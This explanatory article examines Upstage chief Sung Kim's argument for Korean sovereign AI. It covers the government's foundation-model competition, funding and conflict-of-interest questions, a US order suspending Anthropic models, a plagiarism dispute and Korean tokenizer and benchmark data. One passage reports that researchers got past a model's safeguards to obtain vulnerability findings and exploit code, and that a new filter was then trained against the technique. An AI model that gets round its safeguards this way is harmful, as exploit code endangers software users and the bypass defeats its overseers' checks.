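# Sung Kim's case for Korean sovereign AI and domestic foundation models

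## Who is Sung Kim, and what is Korea trying to build?

Sung Kim is a South Korean computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company Upstage in 2020 and runs it as chief executive. Korean newspapers call him Kim Sung-hoon, and he goes by Hunkim online. Since August 2025, Upstage has competed in a government programme to build Korea's own AI models. Kim has become a prominent advocate of that goal, and he would profit if the country acted on his advice.

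### From a search engine to Upstage

While studying computer engineering at Daegu University, Kim developed Kkachine, which the Milken Institute's short biography, *Sung Kim*, describes as Korea's first automated search engine. He co-founded Nara Vision in 1995, a year before graduating, and as its chief technology officer worked on KkebiMail, one of the country's first webmail services. He earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2006 for work on predicting software bugs with machine learning, then did postdoctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He became a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2009, and the Milken Institute lists him as on leave from that post.

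He returned to industry in 2017 as founding head of Clova AI, the AI group of the Korean internet company Naver, and stayed until 2020. Naver later became one of his rivals for government backing. In December 2023, Upstage released its first Solar language model, a small one with 10.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company then built two much more ambitious models for the government programme, Solar Open 1 and Solar Open 2, and published them in January and July 2026. Upstage says more than 200 companies in Korea, the United States, Japan and elsewhere are adopting its AI, according to DigitalToday (2026).

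### What Kim argues

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which others build many applications. Frontier models are the most capable in the world at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, subject to a licence; Korean officials and newspapers usually call such models "open source". Most claims about performance in the debate refer to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, and scores from different versions are not comparable.

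Sovereign AI is, roughly, AI that a country can train, run and change without another country's permission, but people disagree about how much of the supply chain this must cover. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a text about Naver's language model, uses a strict definition, under which the country or company must fully own and control the infrastructure as well as the model. Korea's programme trains its models largely on chips from the American company Nvidia, so a Korean team could own every machine in its data centre and still depend on a foreign supplier for new ones.

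Kim set out most of his case at a press briefing in Seoul on 16 June 2026. Earlier that month the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. Kim said that AI had become "a strategic national asset" and that countries with the technology can cut off supply whenever they choose (Lee, 2026, *Upstage launches AI agent strategy with new ecosystem push*). He argued that switching to Chinese models would not help, because China could do the same (안, 2026, *'美 미토스 사태'가 낳은 교훈⋯업스테이지 대표 "정부 지원 10배 늘려야"*, the fullest Korean account of the briefing). Kim thinks Korea can compete because it is one of the few countries with its own chips, data centres, cloud services, software and applications. He wants the state to fund the effort with at least ten times its present support.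 He also argues that Korean language and culture need models built for them, but press accounts of the briefing do not mention this argument.

Kim also sees the rivalry as a commercial opportunity. He told reporters that Korea should become a "big shrimp", a play on the proverb about the shrimp whose back breaks when whales fight. According to DigitalToday, he claims that many countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia have approached Upstage about designing AI together because they regard Korea as neutral. This argument is as much about sales as security, and it only works if the models are good enough to export.

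It is hard to establish whether Kim's own reasons have changed since 2023, because the clearest statements of Upstage's thinking in 2025 come from a colleague, executive vice president Kwon Soon-il, who put performance first. That August, Kwon rejected an AI that works well only in Korean as a "Galapagos-style isolated system" and said that sovereign AI meant reaching the global frontier. According to Asia Economy's *Upstage Aims for 'AI Technology Leadership'*, the company was then planning a 300-billion-parameter model with over 99% of the performance of the world's best. A month later, Kwon told Yoo (2025), in *From startup to standard-bearer, Upstage leads South Korea's AI ambitions*, that only a global leader has real technological sovereignty.

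By June 2026, the danger of a cut-off had become the leading point in Upstage's public argument. The Anthropic affair is enough to explain that shift, so it is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind. But Kwon's remarks suggest that even before the American order gave Upstage a better example, its case did not depend mainly on the Korean language.

### How the national model project works

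The government's programme, the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, or Dokpamo for short in Korean, is a knockout competition. The Ministry of Science and ICT invited applications on 20 June 2025. Under the original rules, described in Asia Economy's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, the ministry would choose up to five teams, lend them computing power, help them with data and recruitment, and reduce their number through evaluations every six months. Each team would start with about 500 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models, and survivors would get more than 1,000. The ministry wanted the resulting models to be largely open so that other Korean companies could build on them. The project is part of a wider ambition, known in Korea as "AI G3", to join the United States and China among the world's top three AI powers. That goal also heads the government's AI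 action plan of February 2026, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

The ministry set the teams a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading global models released within the previous six months, so every strong American or Chinese release raises it. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index scored between 61 and 63 in August 2026. Ninety-five percent of that is 58 to 60 points, while the best Korean entry scored 47.

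On 4 August 2025, after reviewing documents and hearing presentations, the ministry picked the teams led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and rejected Kakao, KT and the startup Motif Technologies, among others. The five were to share support worth 200 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Asia Economy's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* gives the breakdown. Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research would each receive either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none at first because they were leasing chips to the project. The ministry planned to buy 10 billion won of data for all five to use, and gave each team 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets.

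Upstage led the only team centred on startups, with partners that included the translation company Flitto and the medical AI company Vuno. Its team was also the only one to ask for the money to recruit researchers from abroad. Upstage promised to offer AI services to the public for three years and reach more than 10 million users.

The plan was to drop one team every six months, but on 15 January 2026 the ministry dropped both NC AI and Naver Cloud, the latter over doubts about how independent its model was of foreign technology. It then reopened the competition for one place. Only Motif and another startup, Trillion Labs, applied, according to DigitalToday's *additional call for dokpamoh project receives applications*. Motif, which had failed to get in five months before the cut, won by a narrow margin. It received 768 B200 chips and 11.75 billion won for data, according to DigitalToday's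 *motif technologies joins koreas indigenous ai foundation model project*. That hardware was adequate by the standards of the field. While the ministry was still looking for a fourth team, DigitalToday put Upstage's second-stage allocation at the equivalent of 512 H100s.

The second evaluation ended on 18 August 2026, eliminating Motif and advancing LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The ministry scored the teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert panel and 25 for users. It initially withheld the names of the leaders in each category, saying that publicity after the first round had flattered the winners and stigmatised the rest, but released them after two days of criticism. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists them.

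| What the ministry scored | Points available | Average of the four teams | Leading team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark run by a state agency | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.8 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 professional users | 15 | 17.6 of 25 for both user groups | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | (in the row above) | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

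The weight of each category is a poor guide to how much it affected the result. Expert scores counted for 35 points, but the highest and lowest were only 2.4 points apart. The gap on benchmarks was 4 points. User scores carried the least weight but had the widest gap, 5 points, and Motif did poorly on them. Motif had written its own architecture and its own tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that a model reads and writes. Whether the ministry was right to drop the team with the best score on the global index is disputed.

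Upstage led none of the five components. The ministry published no totals, so outsiders can't tell by how much it qualified. Officials praised it for using its model on the web portal Daum and for running the model on chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

For the third stage, the ministry raised its support from around 768 B200 chips to about 1,000. That looks like a figure per team, since Upstage's consortium alone seems to use nearly that many. Lablup, a consortium member that keeps training runs going when machines fail, says the number of servers working on Solar has doubled from 60 to 120, according to 김 (2026), in *래블업, 업스테이지 '솔라' 규모 확대 뒷받침…"비결은 복구 자동화"*. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 120 of them would hold 960.

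The ministry had planned to hold the third evaluation by the end of 2026, but in September it was reviewing the whole programme, and the press reported that the final round might not happen. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised on Facebook that it would. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, also quotes the independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon, who opposed the review. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing all along and that "what was lacking was our strategy." By October the ministry had confirmed the third stage. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027, a month before a separate programme for frontier models begins.

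### What Kim stands to gain

Kim's advice to the government would, if followed, send money to his own company. The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* calls his framing "self-interested" and adds, fairly, that this does not make it wrong. Kim says that more than half of the investment in Upstage goes into training models, a cost that government chips help cover. He is asking for ten times the support, which would shift more of his company's largest expense to the state.

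Some public money has come as investment. Upstage has raised about 730 billion won in all. Asia Economy's *Upstage, Preparing for IPO with Daum and Timely* (2026) reports that 100 billion won of this came from the National Growth Fund, a government-backed fund for strategic industries, but Jun's *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory* (2026) puts the fund's investment at 560 billion won. If the larger figure is right, the state supplied most of Upstage's capital.

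The company is also preparing to go public. It appointed KB Securities and Mirae Asset Securities as lead underwriters in December 2025, and in June Kim said it had not decided when or on which market to list. An investment banker told Jun that Upstage's place in the national project was "one of the key pillars" of its valuation of more than a trillion won. If Upstage is eliminated in February, it would lose access to chips, and the shares held by Kim, its largest shareholder, could lose value.

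Daum connects these interests. In the first half of 2026 Upstage bought AXZ, which operates the portal, and by July Daum's AI search summaries were running on Solar and FuriosaAI chips. 정 (2026) reports in *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다”…'풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화* that the companies presented this as a sovereign service from the chip up. A month later the same arrangement earned Upstage credit in the second evaluation. The purchase gave Upstage an existing base of users to whom it could demonstrate a model, which few startups have. Upstage plans to use Daum again in the final stage and to add more Asian languages, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*.

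A question about a former official's ties to Upstage also remains unresolved. Ha Jung-woo, an AI researcher at Naver, became an adviser to Upstage in 2021 and received shares as payment. Ha was the president's senior secretary for AI policy from June 2025 to April 2026, and the ministry chose Upstage for the national project during that time. Han Dong-hoon called this a serious conflict of interest while running against Ha for a seat in parliament, which Han won in June 2026.

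Upstage told Jun that it had followed standard procedure. Ha was to earn the shares over six years. When Ha took public office, 4,444 shares not yet earned went back to Kim at their face value of 100 won each, and the other 5,556 went into a blind trust. That split matches 40 months of a 72-month schedule, which fits the company's account. Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Han, was unconvinced. The shares reportedly traded privately for tens of thousands of won, and Hong asked whether Kim might be holding the returned shares for Ha to reclaim after leaving office.

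At the June briefing Kim replied that Ha "does not own a single share in Upstage", in Asia Economy's translation. In 안's Korean account he was a little more guarded, saying that, as he understood it, Ha's holding had all been liquidated. Kim's reply covers what Ha owned in June 2026, but Han's complaint was about August 2025, when by the company's own account Ha still had an interest in the shares or had only recently placed them in trust. Han's complaint rests on that timing and Hong's on the price, and Jun reports no evidence that Ha influenced the selection.

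## Would a Korean model protect Korea if foreign AI were cut off?

Kim warned on 16 June 2026 that the United States or China could cut off Korea's AI. The American order against Anthropic was then four days old, and nobody knew how long it would last. Kim concluded that Korea should "become as self-reliant as we can," in The Next Web's English version of his remarks.

A Korean model would protect Korea from a cutoff only if foreign supply can stop and the Korean model is the best option left when it does. The June order is good evidence that supply can stop, but poor evidence that a Korean model would then be the best option.

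### What the American order did

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive on 12 June required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on.

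The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic thought this trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter quoted in Cyber Security News (2026).

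Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Some press accounts give 18 days, counting to the date of the letter. A group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, after the government approved them on 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

This confirms Kim's claim that foreign supply can stop. A government stopped a commercial product within days of its launch, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was affected too, facing a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

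But the affair is weak evidence that Korea needed Solar. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few Korean companies can have depended on it, and those that did could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. According to DigitalToday's account of the briefing, Upstage itself rated the preview of Solar Open 2 as level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model from a cheaper tier. American customers also lost access, so the order did not single out Korea. A Korean model would matter if Koreans lost every strong American model for months or years. The June order made such a cutoff easier to imagine, but it does little to show that one is likely.

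### Could Korea fall back on foreign open-weight models?

Kim's warning about China applies to models that customers reach over the internet, but it applies poorly to open-weight models. Once a Korean company has downloaded the parameters, neither the developer nor its government can take them back, and the model will run as well in five years as it does today. A country worried about cut-offs could store the best open-weight models as they come out.

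*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis by Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives two reasons why that might not be enough. First, licences are getting tighter. A business that sells access to AI models and makes more than $20 million a year must now negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3. Second, a developer that publishes its weights today may stop. Kan, Wang and Patel imagine an organisation in 2028 that cannot let its data leave the building and is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody has released anything better. They conclude that the only complete solution is to train your own model and run it on your own chips.

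Both problems concern future models. A stricter licence on the next release generally doesn't change the terms of earlier ones. So open weights that have already been downloaded lose their value gradually, as better models come out, whereas access to an online service can end suddenly.

On the first day of a complete American cut-off, a Korean company choosing on performance alone would probably pick Chinese weights it had already downloaded. Kan and colleagues rank Motif 3 as the best open-weight model from outside China, which implies that the best open-weight models are Chinese. They put Solar Open 2 about ten points below Motif 3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Solar would become the better choice only if Chinese releases also stopped and Upstage then kept improving Solar until it overtook the last of them.

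That could happen, and it is the basis for the strongest version of Kim's argument. Korea cannot download a team that has recently trained a large model from scratch and knows how to train the next one. On this view, the public money spent on Solar is more like the cost of keeping a shipyard open in peacetime than the price of a spare ship. But in an emergency, such a team would probably do better to take the strongest foreign weights available and train them further, which the rules of the national project forbid.

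### Does a Korean model keep data safer?

A second security argument is that a hospital or ministry that uses an online model has to send its documents to the company that runs the model. Anthropic, for example, required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. If the customer runs a model on its own machines, the documents stay there.

This is an obvious pitch for Upstage, which sells document-processing software to businesses. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has said Upstage's customers include governments and regulated industries, the kind of buyers most likely to care. But press accounts of Kim's June briefing and of the July launch of Solar Open 2 do not report him making the argument. The closest he came was a point about hardware. *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"* (안, 2026) quotes him as saying that some recent models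 need 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, whereas Upstage designed Solar Open 2 to run on two. He presented this as a practical matter, since companies have to be able to afford the model.

Solar Open 2 has to be compressed to fit on two B200 chips. Its 250 billion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and two B200s hold less than 400. Upstage's published instructions for the model, reproduced in Interfaze's *Solar Open2 250B*, are for eight chips with at least 141 gigabytes each. At the launch, the Korean company Nota AI released a compressed version that stores each parameter less precisely and removes parts of the network. Nota AI says that the loss of quality is minimal.

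Running a model locally keeps documents in the building no matter who trained it, so Chinese or American open weights offer the same advantage. A customer might still prefer Korean weights out of distrust, since nobody can inspect billions of parameters and rule out behaviour that the developer planted or failed to notice. That could be decisive for a defence ministry. For most companies, though, keeping data in-house is a reason to use open weights from any country, and Solar would have to win on quality or price.

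### How much of Solar depends on American suppliers?

Upstage trained its first model for the project on American hardware. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster of 480 Nvidia B200s and a plan to finish the main training run within three months. The team chose a size of about 100 billion parameters because that was what those chips could train in that time.

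In March 2026 Upstage agreed to add chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. It began deploying MI355 processors and said it would also use AMD hardware for the national project. Kim called AMD "a cornerstone of global AI computing infrastructure" (Lee, 2026, *Upstage deepens partnership with AMD to power sovereign AI push*). Upstage said the deal would diversify Korea's sovereign AI infrastructure. The deal protects Upstage if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but not against Washington, which can restrict exports by both companies. AMD and Amazon also own shares in Upstage, having joined a funding round in August 2025, but a minority shareholder cannot turn a model off.

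Like downloaded weights, chips already in a Korean data centre will keep working after the maker stops selling them. Rented capacity on a foreign cloud is less secure, because the provider can close the account as quickly as Anthropic closed Fable 5. A chip embargo would therefore leave the current Solar running but hinder its successor, on which Kim's argument depends. A US government hostile enough to deny Korea every American model would probably block chip sales too.

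An embargo would hurt both sides, because SK Hynix is one of Nvidia's most important memory suppliers. This gives Korea some leverage and makes a total cut-off of models less likely, but Korea would have that leverage with or without Solar.

Daum's search summaries are the best example so far of Korean chips replacing Nvidia's. 정 explains that Daum's search engine finds documents relevant to a user's question, and Solar summarises them on FuriosaAI's RNGD processors. 유 (2026), in *업스테이지·다음·퓨리오사AI 뭉쳤다···국산 '풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화*, describes it as the first commercial service of its kind. It shows that Upstage can run at least one product without Nvidia. Training is much harder, because hundreds of chips have to work on one job for months, and nobody has trained a Solar model of this size on FuriosaAI's hardware. FuriosaAI also relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its chips. Kan and colleagues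 judge that FuriosaAI and Rebellions, another Korean chipmaker, remain behind Nvidia and AMD in deployment scale, software maturity and commercial availability. They argue that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but that money alone won't guarantee it the latest processors.

Upstage also relied on other developers' models. AI models generated about 4.5 trillion of the 19.7 trillion tokens in Solar Open 1's main training run. The *Solar Open Technical Report* identifies these models as Upstage's earlier Solar Pro 2 and other open models with permissive licences. To work out which practice questions were hard, the team compared answers from Solar Pro 2 and two Chinese models, GLM-4.5-Air and one of Alibaba's Qwen family. If foreign developers stopped publishing weights, Upstage could keep using the old models but would lose access to better ones for this work.

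### Did Upstage copy a Chinese model?

On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the results of the first evaluation, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean startup Sionic AI, accused Upstage of borrowing much more than that. Ko wrote that Solar Open 1 looked like a copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with some further training. If so, Upstage had broken the central rule of a taxpayer-funded project. Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation parameters.

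Normalisation parameters are a tiny part of a model. They are the numbers each layer uses to rescale the signals passing through it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the lengths of both lists as vectors. Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0, so 0.968 looks damning.

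It isn't, because normalisation parameters usually start at 1 and tend to stay positive. If the values in two unrelated models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the products of paired entries average 1 × 1 = 1, and the squares in each list average 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. The expected cosine is about 1/1.04, or 0.96. A standard deviation of 0.18 would give almost exactly Ko's figure.

The remedy is to subtract each list's average before comparing them, which gives the Pearson correlation. Sionic AI later did this itself. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds useful comparisons with INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly built on GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated model from Microsoft.

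| Models compared | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 1 and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, Solar is more like Microsoft's model than like GLM, which it allegedly copied. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM and found that matching layers were hardly more alike than mismatched ones. It cautions that normalisation parameters alone cannot show where a model came from. Still, INTELLECT-3's correlation with GLM remained close to 1 after training, so Solar's near-zero correlation is strong evidence that Solar is not a lightly retrained GLM.

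Kim had responded long before that analysis was complete. On 2 January he invited about 70 people from industry and government to a public verification in Seoul, which about 2,000 more watched online. He showed them training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. KoreaTechDesk reported that he called these records a "parenting diary". In them, the model began with random parameters, made large errors and slowly improved. The records were better evidence than any similarity score, because a copied model would have started out competent.

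Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's has about 196,000 entries and GLM's has about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar's. He said tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%.

One of Kim's arguments was bad. He pointed out that the parameters Ko had compared make up only 0.0004% of the model and, according to DigitalToday, said this showed that the other 99.9996% were completely different. Ko had not examined those other parameters, so they could have been identical.

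Ko deleted the original report and made a lesser accusation, that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so. Kim replied that developers of major open models don't publish their training code, so there was nothing to copy. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports both claims. Upstage did admit to using parts of a public codebase in the software for running Solar, and corrected the licence notice. It also disclosed the model's design in its technical report, dated 5 January. Solar Open 1 sends each token to eight of 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one that all tokens share. The team kept this arrangement close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

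On 3 January Ko apologised, saying he had wanted to raise the matter quickly and had published before checking further. The science minister thanked both men and said the debate had shown him a bright future for Korean AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ha Jung-woo, the presidential secretary who had once received Upstage shares, agreed with the minister "100%". Because he had received those shares, Ha would have done better to stay out of the debate.

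### Why did Upstage pass and Naver fail?

Twelve days after Ko's apology, the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for reusing Chinese parameters. To handle images and sound as well as text, Naver's model used encoders, separate networks that turn a picture or recording into numbers the language model can process. Kan and colleagues say both the image and audio encoders came from Alibaba's Qwen family. DigitalToday's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* says Naver had fine-tuned the image encoder, but Asia Business Daily says Naver used the parameters unchanged.

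The ministry's rule allows teams to use open-source designs but requires them to reset the parameters and retrain them on their own data. Under that rule, Upstage's borrowing from GLM was permitted, but Naver's from Qwen was not. Naver protested that it had developed the core of the model, the part that reasons, with its own technology, and had chosen a proven outside component for efficiency and compatibility. It also said that it had its own encoder, but the ministry disregarded that explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Kan and colleagues are more sympathetic to Naver, saying that the government was unclear about what teams could reuse and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

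Disqualifying Naver makes little sense as protection against a cut-off. Naver had already downloaded Alibaba's encoder, so Alibaba could not have recalled it. Washington, however, could stop the next shipment of chips to any team in the competition. The rule is easier to defend as a test of skill, since a team that has trained every part of its model can presumably do so again. But if skill was the test, whether Naver really had its own encoder mattered a good deal, and the ministry refused to consider the evidence on that question because of its timing.

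Foreign ownership seems to have been treated even less consistently. Kan and colleagues heard that expert reviewers in the second evaluation worried that Motif's foreign investors might take its technology abroad, even though the project requires teams to publish their technical components. Motif was eliminated, while Upstage advanced with Amazon and AMD among its shareholders.

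## Do Korean language and culture need a Korean model?

On 30 December 2025, Kim presented Solar Open 1 at the national project's first public event in Seoul and promised to create "the most authentically Korean AI". Asia Economy's *Upstage* reports that he wanted a model that understands context, emotion and nuance and can switch between formal and informal speech. His example was "To Mother", a song by the group g.o.d in which a poor mother says she dislikes jjajangmyeon, noodles in black bean sauce, so that her son can have them. Kim said that Solar could explain why the mother "dislikes" the noodles, but that global models missed the point.

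In January he called Solar "the most Korean yet global AI", according to Asia Economy's *"National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance*. The word "global" matters because a few months earlier Kwon had dismissed AI that works well only in Korean.

The noodle story is weak evidence. Kim chose it, Asia Economy names no model that failed, and a reader who knows little about Korea can still see that the mother is lying out of love. But the promise depends on three claims that can be checked. The first is that Korean text costs more to process on foreign models, which is true, though the extra cost is modest. The second is that those models know less about Korea. Some know much less, but the best do not seem to. The third is that they judge contested matters from a foreign point of view, which is plausible, but almost nobody outside Upstage has tested it.

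### Does Korean cost more to process?

The Korean language does need a Korean model, because of how developers build tokenizers. Upstage built Solar's tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a longer token. A Korean syllable takes three bytes. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get their own tokens while ordinary Korean words stay in pieces. Upstage took 22% of its sample from Korean web text to avoid this.

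The usual measure of efficiency is bytes per token, where higher is better. In its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Upstage Solar Team gives Solar 5.40 on general Korean text and the best global model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 4.36. For one million bytes of Korean, that works out as:

- Solar: 1,000,000 ÷ 5.40 ≈ 185,000 tokens
- Qwen3.5: 1,000,000 ÷ 4.36 ≈ 229,000 tokens

Qwen3.5 therefore needs 24% more tokens for the same text, and Upstage says the least efficient global tokenizers need almost twice as many as Solar. Providers usually charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number at once, so a Korean user of a foreign model pays more and reaches that limit sooner. But token prices vary between models by much more than 24%, so Solar's more efficient tokenizer would rarely determine which model is cheaper.

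The saving is also smaller for models that reason at length before answering. *Solar Open 2 in Korean Blind Comparisons*, from aib.vote, a Korean site where users compare anonymous models, reports an average of 3,556 output tokens per answer, including 2,576 of hidden reasoning. In its training data for Korean office work, Upstage had the model reason in English and answer in Korean. If Solar also reasoned in English on aib.vote, its Korean tokenizer saved tokens only in the remaining 980. A tokenizer as inefficient as Qwen3.5's would have added about 235 tokens, or 7% of the total.

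A developer can also get part of the gain without designing a new tokenizer. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes how Motif, later Upstage's rival in the national project, added about 19,000 Korean tokens to one of OpenAI's tokenizers. That raised the tokenizer's Korean bytes per token by 12.6%. Upstage measured a 36% gap on Korean answers between the first Solar and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose tokenizer is closely related to the one Motif extended. Motif's addition would close about a third of that gap if the two companies' test texts are comparable.

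### Where does the Korean training text come from?

Korean makes up only 0.8% of indexed web content. It ranks 17th by size in FineWeb 2, a large open collection of web text in many languages. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, 13 trillion of the 19.7 trillion tokens in Solar Open 1's main training run were general English text, and 1.1 trillion were general Korean text.

Upstage made up for the shortage with synthetic text, written by AI models. Synthetic text rose from 10% of the data in the first phase of training to 64% in a later one. In one passage Upstage describes all 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens as Korean, which seems inconsistent with its own breakdown. The Korean maths and science problems it later trained the model on were entirely synthetic.

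Synthetic text is better for teaching skills than for teaching facts about Korea. A model can turn one Korean encyclopaedia article into ten exercises, but it can't reliably describe a local custom that was missing from its training data. Some of the models Upstage used to generate text were foreign, so gaps in their knowledge of Korea could have carried over to Upstage's own model. Upstage therefore added 500 billion tokens of hand-picked Korean text in the final phase. It also created questions that require combining several documents on Korean history and culture, for example by tracing a chain of causes.

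More than 80% of Solar Open 2's training mix is English, and the rest is split between Korean, Japanese and everything else. This is a sensible choice, since much of the best material on science and programming is in English and reasoning skills carry over well between languages. But it makes the "most Korean" AI largely an English-trained model with carefully chosen Korean additions, and Upstage could in principle make similar additions to somebody else's model.

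### Do foreign models know less about Korea?

Upstage tested Solar Open 2 on nine Korean benchmarks. These are its scores beside those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

| Benchmark | Subject | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro | Professional licensing exams | 78.4 | 78.9 | 78.1 |
| CLIcK | Language and culture | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
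| HAE-RAE | Language and culture | 73.8 | 73.1 | 69.4 |
| HRM8K | Mathematics | 92.2 | 93.4 | 91.3 |
| KBL | Law | 75.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| KorMedMCQA | Medicine | 93.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Ko-AIME (Upstage's own) | Mathematics | 97.7 | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| KBank-MMLU (Upstage's own) | Finance | 80.8 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| Ko-GDPval (Upstage's own) | Office work | 86.8 | 85.0 | 59.4 |
| **Average of all nine** | | **85.4** | **84.9** | **80.8** |
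| **Average of the six public tests** | | **83.9** | **83.6** | **83.0** |

Solar has the highest average across the nine tests, but on the public ones it leads GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, by less than one point. Most of its larger lead across all nine comes from Ko-GDPval, a set of 170 office tasks that Upstage wrote. Upstage also trained Solar on synthetic tasks of the same kind, although it says it removed any that overlapped with the benchmark. Solar Open 1, which was already a Korean model, scored 3.4 on Ko-GDPval, so the jump to 86.8 must come much more from training on office work than from knowledge of Korea.

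Upstage ran all these tests itself, and the only American models it included were GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small, fast models rather than flagships. Haiku did badly on the cultural tests, scoring 53.5 on CLIcK and 38.5 on HAE-RAE, so Kim's claim is clearly true of it. But GPT-5.4 mini scored 89.6 on CLIcK, which shows that the claim is not true of foreign models in general and that a foreign developer can get very close to Solar without building a specifically Korean model.

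High scores on these benchmarks are also weak evidence that a model can use what it knows. In *KLEAR*, Seoyeon Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,340 questions from CLIcK and two other Korean benchmarks and found that 61.1% required only recall. They tested three Korean models, including Solar Open 1, on the full set. Among the questions that required more than recall, accuracy fell from 88.5% when the question stated how a rule fit the case to 60.0% when the model had to choose between competing rules. They also wrote harder questions that rely on the same facts as existing ones. The Korean models often got these wrong even when given the facts, so more Korean training text alone may not fix the problem.

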